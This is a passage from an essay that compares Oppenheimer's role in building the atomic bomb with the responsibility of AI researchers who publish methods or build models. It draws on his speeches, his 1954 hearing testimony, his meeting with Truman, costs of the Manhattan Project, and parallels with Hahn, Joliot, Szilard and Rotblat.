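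Oppenheimer knowingly took part in a project to bomb a city. Kutz's principle, that people who join in a group's action share accountability for it, plainly applies to him, but it hardly applies to someone whose paper a stranger misuses.

### The speeches of 1945 and 1947

On 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning as director, Oppenheimer spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. The laboratory has published the speech as Oppenheimer's *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He listed the reasons his colleagues had given for building the bomb: fear that Germany would get it first, curiosity, a sense of adventure, a belief that the world ought to know what was possible, and confidence that the United States would handle it better than other countries. He thought all of these were true, but that the real reason was "an organic necessity", and he added, "If you are a scientist, you cannot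 stop such a thing."

Oppenheimer justified building the bomb as inevitable and did not apologise for it, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says in introducing its excerpts from *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*. But he spent most of the speech on what should happen next. He called the situation a very grave crisis and warned that atomic bombs would be cheap for any country that wanted them. He proposed a temporary international agreement under which a joint commission would develop atomic energy, countries would exchange scientists and students, and nobody would make bombs.

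Oppenheimer's phrase "organic necessity" makes a stronger claim than the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. That excuse requires a likely rival, but Oppenheimer was claiming that scientists could not have refrained, simply because they were scientists. The historical record contradicts this, since American physicists had withheld important papers since 1940 and at least one scientist had left Los Alamos before the bomb was finished.

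The speech is also awkward for anyone who cites Oppenheimer as a warning against publishing. He told his audience that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is", and that scientists must value sharing knowledge with anyone who is interested and be "willing to take the consequences". But he did not conclude that the secrets of the bomb should be published at once. He thought secrecy about atomic energy was an international problem that the United States should not settle alone or with only Britain.

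Oppenheimer's most quoted remark, from a 1947 lecture, is that "the physicists have known sin" and could not lose the knowledge. Just before this, he had said that physicists felt "a peculiarly intimate responsibility" for suggesting, supporting and largely achieving atomic weapons, and that the use of these weapons had mercilessly shown the evil of modern war. The sin therefore seems to lie in helping to make the bomb, and perhaps in its use. He did not count publishing as part of the sin, although he said that the physics behind the bomb "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals". A page later he affirmed that scientists have a duty to communicate what they find, while warning that it would be "tragic naivete" to expect this to ensure that people use it well.

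### Two passages about something "technically sweet"

The 1954 hearing was about whether Oppenheimer could keep his access to secret information. The charges concerned his past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far more powerful fusion reaction. In October 1949, a government advisory committee he chaired had recommended against developing it. President Truman decided to go ahead the following January. Physicists had no workable design until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951.

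Oppenheimer first used the phrase on 13 April, while his own lawyer was questioning him. He was explaining that his committee would have written a very different report on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 if it had known what physicists knew by early 1951. In his judgement, if something is "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and the argument over how to use it starts only after you have succeeded. He added that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making.

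The second passage, from 16 April, concerns only the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer told the board's chairman, Gordon Gray, that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that people could reasonably oppose on technical grounds. He said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon. In an answer earlier that day, he had called the bomb both a lovely piece of technical work and "a dreadful weapon".

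In both passages he was describing how he and his colleagues had behaved, without recommending it. He also had a motive to describe it this way, because the government suspected him of having delayed the hydrogen bomb out of disloyalty, and it helped his case if his views had depended on the quality of the design. But testimony from Gordon Dean, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, supports his account. Dean said that Oppenheimer left a meeting about the new design in June 1951 "almost thrilled".

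Gray also asked when his strong moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb had developed. Oppenheimer said they developed when he realised "that we would tend to use any weapon we had". He distinguished sharply between developing a weapon and committing oneself to using it, but said the country had not done so in practice. People rarely quote this answer, though it is more useful to a researcher than the remark about sweetness. It means he had been relying on a later decision about use to deal with his doubts, and had stopped believing anyone would really make that decision.

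### What he said to Truman

Oppenheimer met Truman on 25 October 1945 and said something about blood on hands. Nobody recorded the conversation. In Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023), the historian Bill Black compares the surviving accounts.

The earliest is a memo Truman sent to the diplomat Dean Acheson about six months later. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist who had spent most of the meeting wringing his hands and saying they had blood on them. That December, according to the journal of another official, David Lilienthal, Truman claimed to have answered that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it.

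The more dramatic versions came later. Acheson told the *New York Times* in 1969 that he had been in the room, but Truman's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson. Two books have Truman offer Oppenheimer a handkerchief to wipe his hands. Black doubts this because Truman mentioned no handkerchief in either 1946 account. A biographer who had interviewed Oppenheimer gives a gentler exchange, in which Oppenheimer says, "I feel we have blood on our hands," and Truman tells him it will all come out in the wash.

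We therefore don't know whether Oppenheimer was confessing his own guilt or reporting how scientists felt. Black suspects Truman was really annoyed because Oppenheimer, by taking the blame for the bomb, was also taking the credit, and Truman wanted both for himself. Truman's claim to sole responsibility settles little, because even when the person who gives an order is fully to blame, the people who made it possible to carry out may be to blame too.

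### How people in AI use him

Metz (2023) reports in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that when people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about going ahead with whatever is technically sweet. According to Metz, Hinton no longer says this.

Metz's version of Oppenheimer's line is almost word for word, but it leaves out the part about arguing only after the technical success. The cut turns the line into a reason to go ahead, when the full version describes people who put off the most important question until it was too late to affect whether the thing was built. Hinton was right to stop using the line, since finding a problem attractive doesn't justify the risk to others. In the same interview, he still consoled himself with the excuse that somebody else would have done the work, which at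 least concerns what difference he made.

The film *Oppenheimer* made the comparison much more popular in July 2023. Its director, Christopher Nolan, said that leading AI researchers had told him they saw the present as their "Oppenheimer moment" and were looking to history to learn what responsibilities scientists have. He did not name them, so his remark is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Three years later, *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) was still presenting it to readers.

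Oppenheimer's fame may explain part of the comparison's appeal. Physics Today (2023) calls him and his colleagues rare examples of weapons designers whom history remembers. Writers may also have exaggerated their importance. Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics that historians of science are biased towards putting scientists at the centre of their stories. His own recent book on Truman and the bomb is mostly about people other than scientists.

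Other writers use the comparison to discuss ownership rather than guilt. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) imagines that a private company builds the atomic bomb in 1945 and offers Truman a demonstration, but its bombs have a switch that disarms them near cities. He is criticizing Anthropic, which was resisting the government's demands for wider military use of its models. He concludes that we can no longer choose whether to build such weapons, only whom to trust with them, and he prefers the government.

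Torenberg wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in defence companies and in competitors of Anthropic. The firm could therefore gain if the government turned to less restrictive suppliers. His question is still fair, but he assumes that somebody holds the weapon and can set conditions on its use. After a researcher publishes a method or a company releases open weights, neither they nor the government can set such conditions. Torenberg also treats the film's scene with Truman as unusually faithful to history, but Black's comparison makes that hard to accept.

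Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, asks whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He complains that a few people collect the profits from AI and leave the public with the risks. This is a reason to regulate companies, but it is little help in deciding what an individual author should do.

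Nathan Lambert, who trains openly published language models, rejects most of the comparison in Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*. He argues that the Manhattan Project had a clear target, while AI has none that anyone can specify. Nuclear materials emit radiation that inspectors can detect, but training a model looks much like other computing. He adds that preprints spread AI research to a vast number of people, while few had access to nuclear physics. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

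Lambert is right about general methods, since nobody could have listed what the transformer would eventually do. His point is less convincing for a program that breaks into computers, which has as definite a target as most weapons. The bomb's target also looks clearer in hindsight, since in early 1939 Fermi thought even a chain reaction was unlikely.

### Feature by feature

The comparison applies differently to people who publish a method and people who build a model but don't release it. The table therefore compares Oppenheimer with both the researchers who published the transformer and the staff of a company with a powerful unreleased model.

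| | Oppenheimer at Los Alamos | The transformer's authors, 2017 | Developers of an unreleased model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A bomb to use in war | Better translation | A general system, mostly for sale |
| Employer | The US government, through a university | Mostly Google | A private company |
| Secrecy | Secret until Hiroshima | Full paper | Methods mostly unpublished |
| Foreseeable harm | Thousands of deaths | Better spam | Well-documented fraud and hacking, possibly worse |
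| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new uranium or plutonium | Skilled teams can rebuild the design | Very easy if the weights get out |
| What limits a follower | Material and factories | Chips, data and money | The method, as well as chips |
| Influence afterwards | Adviser to the government | Hardly any over readers | Can restrict or withdraw the model |

"Attention Is All You Need" differs from Oppenheimer's work in every row of the table. The developers of the unreleased model are closer to him in secrecy and in how much harm they can foresee, and some of their employers sell to armed forces. Their purpose is still different, because a hospital and an army can use the same model, whereas the bomb built at Los Alamos had one intended use.

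The purpose of the work affects which justifications are available. Many of the physicists joined because they feared that Hitler alone would have the bomb. Lambert thinks many of them felt they had to succeed or die, while AI researchers are pursuing success even though it may hurt us. AI companies give a similar reason when they say that a less careful rival would otherwise lead, but they chose to enter a race they helped create, and no enemy was at war with them when they began.

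In 2022, Ord hoped that new technologies such as AI would avoid an arms race like the one that drove the development of the bomb, because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI isn't a weapon. The second reason is weaker now that models can break into well-defended networks. The American and Chinese governments have also begun to treat AI as a field of strategic rivalry. The analogy with the 1940s is therefore somewhat closer now for governments and large companies, though not for a student posting a preprint.

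Oppenheimer's experience after the war is a warning to researchers who expect to control what they have built. He advised the government for years, and having directed Los Alamos made him hard for presidents and generals to ignore. Yet Truman rejected his committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb within three months. Oppenheimer offered to step down as chairman in 1950 because of the disagreement, but the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded him to stay. He later told his security hearing that advising the government was different from running a laboratory. In June 1954 the commission voted four to one to deny him access to secrets.

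### What the bomb cost, and what computing power changes

Most of the money for the atomic bomb went to factories. Ord puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. About two-thirds of that paid for construction. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand US residents.

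| Part of the project | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee, mainly uranium enrichment | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington, plutonium production | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Research and development elsewhere | 4% |
| Everything else | 12% |

If Oppenheimer had published everything that Los Alamos and the other research laboratories learned, a country that copied the whole project would have saved at most 8% of the cost. It would still have had to build the equivalent of Oak Ridge and Hanford before it had a bomb.

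That figure understates the value of the science in two ways. Ord points out that scientists were cheap to hire but very hard to find, and no country could have produced many more of the best ones during the war. The Americans also had to pursue several methods of enrichment and two kinds of bomb at once because they didn't know which would work, and a country that knew their results could have skipped much of that. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, so knowing that plutonium would work could have saved such a country most of the expense of Oak Ridge.

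Computing power plays a similar part in AI. Building a leading model from the transformer paper also took thousands of chips, which few people had. Publishing a method is therefore less like handing out finished bombs, and the chips are physical goods that governments can control.

But the parallel is limited, because a better AI method can reduce the computing a follower needs. If a model costs $100 million to train and a new method cuts the computing by a factor of ten, a follower who reads the paper saves about $90 million. Publishing the method then removes most of the material barrier as well as the cost of the research. Something similar happened with uranium enrichment after the war, when small teams got centrifuges to work with fairly minor innovations. Ord reports that the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the older methods. A paper on centrifuges would be a better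 nuclear counterpart to the transformer paper than anything from Los Alamos.

Chips are also commercial goods that people can rent by the hour. A large AI company already owns them, so a method may be all it lacks. For the countries trying to build a bomb in 1945, fissile material was usually harder to get than the method.

Open weights have no nuclear counterpart. Soon after the war, the Americans estimated that they could make 16 to 18 bombs a year, and each one needed its own uranium or plutonium. A trained model is a file that people can copy as often as they like. They still need computing power to run it, and running thousands of agents at once takes a lot, but a fraudster who wants to clone one voice may need only a good laptop. The comparison with the bomb therefore understates how fast an open model can spread, though it exaggerates the damage one copy can usually do.

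### Oppenheimer did not publish a method

The largest difference is that Oppenheimer ran a secret weapons project, while the dispute in AI is largely about whether to publish. His work killed people because his own government used it as intended, and the scientists at Los Alamos did not have to consider what strangers might do with a published paper.

Oppenheimer made a similar distinction. In his farewell speech, he gave three reasons why the bomb had affected scientists so deeply. Two were the speed with which new science had come to threaten people's lives and the suddenness of the bomb's arrival. The third was that scientists had laid the foundation for atomic weapons and then done much of the work of building them as well. Publishing a general AI method corresponds only to laying the foundation. A critic who says the researchers share the blame for a particular misuse can't rely on Oppenheimer's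 guilt and needs an argument about what they could foresee and prevent.

The mismatch also weakens the case of companies that cite the bomb to defend secrecy. Los Alamos kept its methods from the public, but that did not protect the people of Hiroshima. A laboratory that withholds its research is still responsible for what it builds and whom it supplies.

The secrecy did not hold either. Oppenheimer told the hearing that by far the gravest known leak came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer thought that dividing the staff into smaller compartments would not have helped, because Fuchs could have done the damage with what he knew from his own work. Trusted employees can leak AI companies' secrets too, and ideas can also get out without spies. Lambert reports an estimate that most new ideas from closed AI laboratories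 reached the open-source or academic world within 18 months.

### Hahn, Joliot, Szilard and Rotblat

Other physicists are closer parallels to AI authors than Oppenheimer is. Otto Hahn, who published his evidence of fission almost immediately, most resembles Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986 or Vaswani and his colleagues in 2017. He was reporting basic science and had no weapon in mind. Ord notes that Hahn published despite his concerns about the Nazi regime. He could hardly have foreseen the consequences in detail, since physicists had not yet explained his result.

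Hahn heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, while the British were holding him in England with other German scientists. The officer in charge reported that Hahn was shattered and felt personally responsible for the deaths. His distress is easy to understand, but few people would say he did wrong by publishing. Hinton's regret is closer to Hahn's distress than to anything Oppenheimer is known to have felt about the bomb.

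Joliot is a good comparison for AI researchers who publish after being warned of a specific danger. He knew why Szilard wanted him to withhold his results, considered the request and published anyway, for reasons that would sound familiar to AI researchers. A researcher who releases the code of a hacking agent in 2026 is in much the same position. Joliot is easier to excuse in one respect, because he had no way of knowing that his readers would soon be at war, whereas criminals are already using AI to attack computers.

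Szilard is the best match for people who warn about AI and help build it. He tried to keep the chain reaction secret, then helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in the bomb because he feared a German one. In 1945 he organised a petition asking the government to give Japan an informed chance to surrender and to consider the danger of an arms race. Ord thinks that racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew, but concludes that the scientists' technical work considerably sped up the Soviet bomb and that their efforts to shape events did not clearly do good overall. Einstein, who had signed the letter to Roosevelt for Szilard, said after the war that he "would have done nothing" had he known the Germans would fail.

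The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is a better comparison for employees. He came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and left. People usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*, he recalled that the authorities let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. He turned to medical physics, helped found the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

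Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, and because he had to keep quiet, he could not use it to persuade anyone else to leave. Employees who leave AI companies can often say more. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Galloway wrote his column after a 27-year-old's resignation set off what he calls a global panic. Speaking out may have more effect than withdrawing one person's labour. But Rotblat left before the bomb existed, whereas an author who leaves a company cannot take back a method already in print. For someone who has published, Rotblat's later work on arms control is more relevant than his resignation.

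### What the comparison can still support

Some of Oppenheimer's experience applies to AI. His account of technical sweetness is good evidence that able people can put off considering how their work will be used until after they have succeeded. In AI, that is often too late, because by then a laboratory may have promised the researchers a publication and shown the result to dozens of people. His answer to Gray also suggests that a later decision about use may never come. Researchers who publish a hazardous method because they expect governments or companies to control its use should therefore check whether anybody is preparing to do so.

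Success can also speed up others' work, even when the method is secret. Oppenheimer told Gray that the Soviet Union might well have built a bomb eventually if the Americans had done nothing during the war, but not nearly so soon. He blamed the American success, the publicity, the weapon's prestige and espionage. He was taking the acceleration view of responsibility, though he had every reason to say that the Soviets would have managed anyway. His point applies more to companies that announce a striking new model than to authors whose papers few people read.

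The project's history also supports outside review. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and burn up the world. Oppenheimer informed his superior, Arthur Compton, and further calculations soon convinced the group that it could not happen. Ord credits them for checking, but secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the work, and the scientists wanted the bomb to be possible. Los Alamos scientists later made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion, and the hydrogen bomb's yield was about three times the five megatons they had predicted. AI companies that test their own secret models for catastrophic risks are in a similar position, and could let outsiders check the work without publishing the method.

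The comparison is perhaps most useful to people who justify their work by pointing to a rival. Oppenheimer said in his farewell speech that the fear of a German bomb "wore off a little" as it became clear that the Allies would win. Nearly everyone kept working, although many had started because of that fear. A laboratory that builds dangerous AI because a less careful rival would otherwise build it first could write down what evidence about the rival would make it stop, and ask an outsider to check for that evidence every few months.
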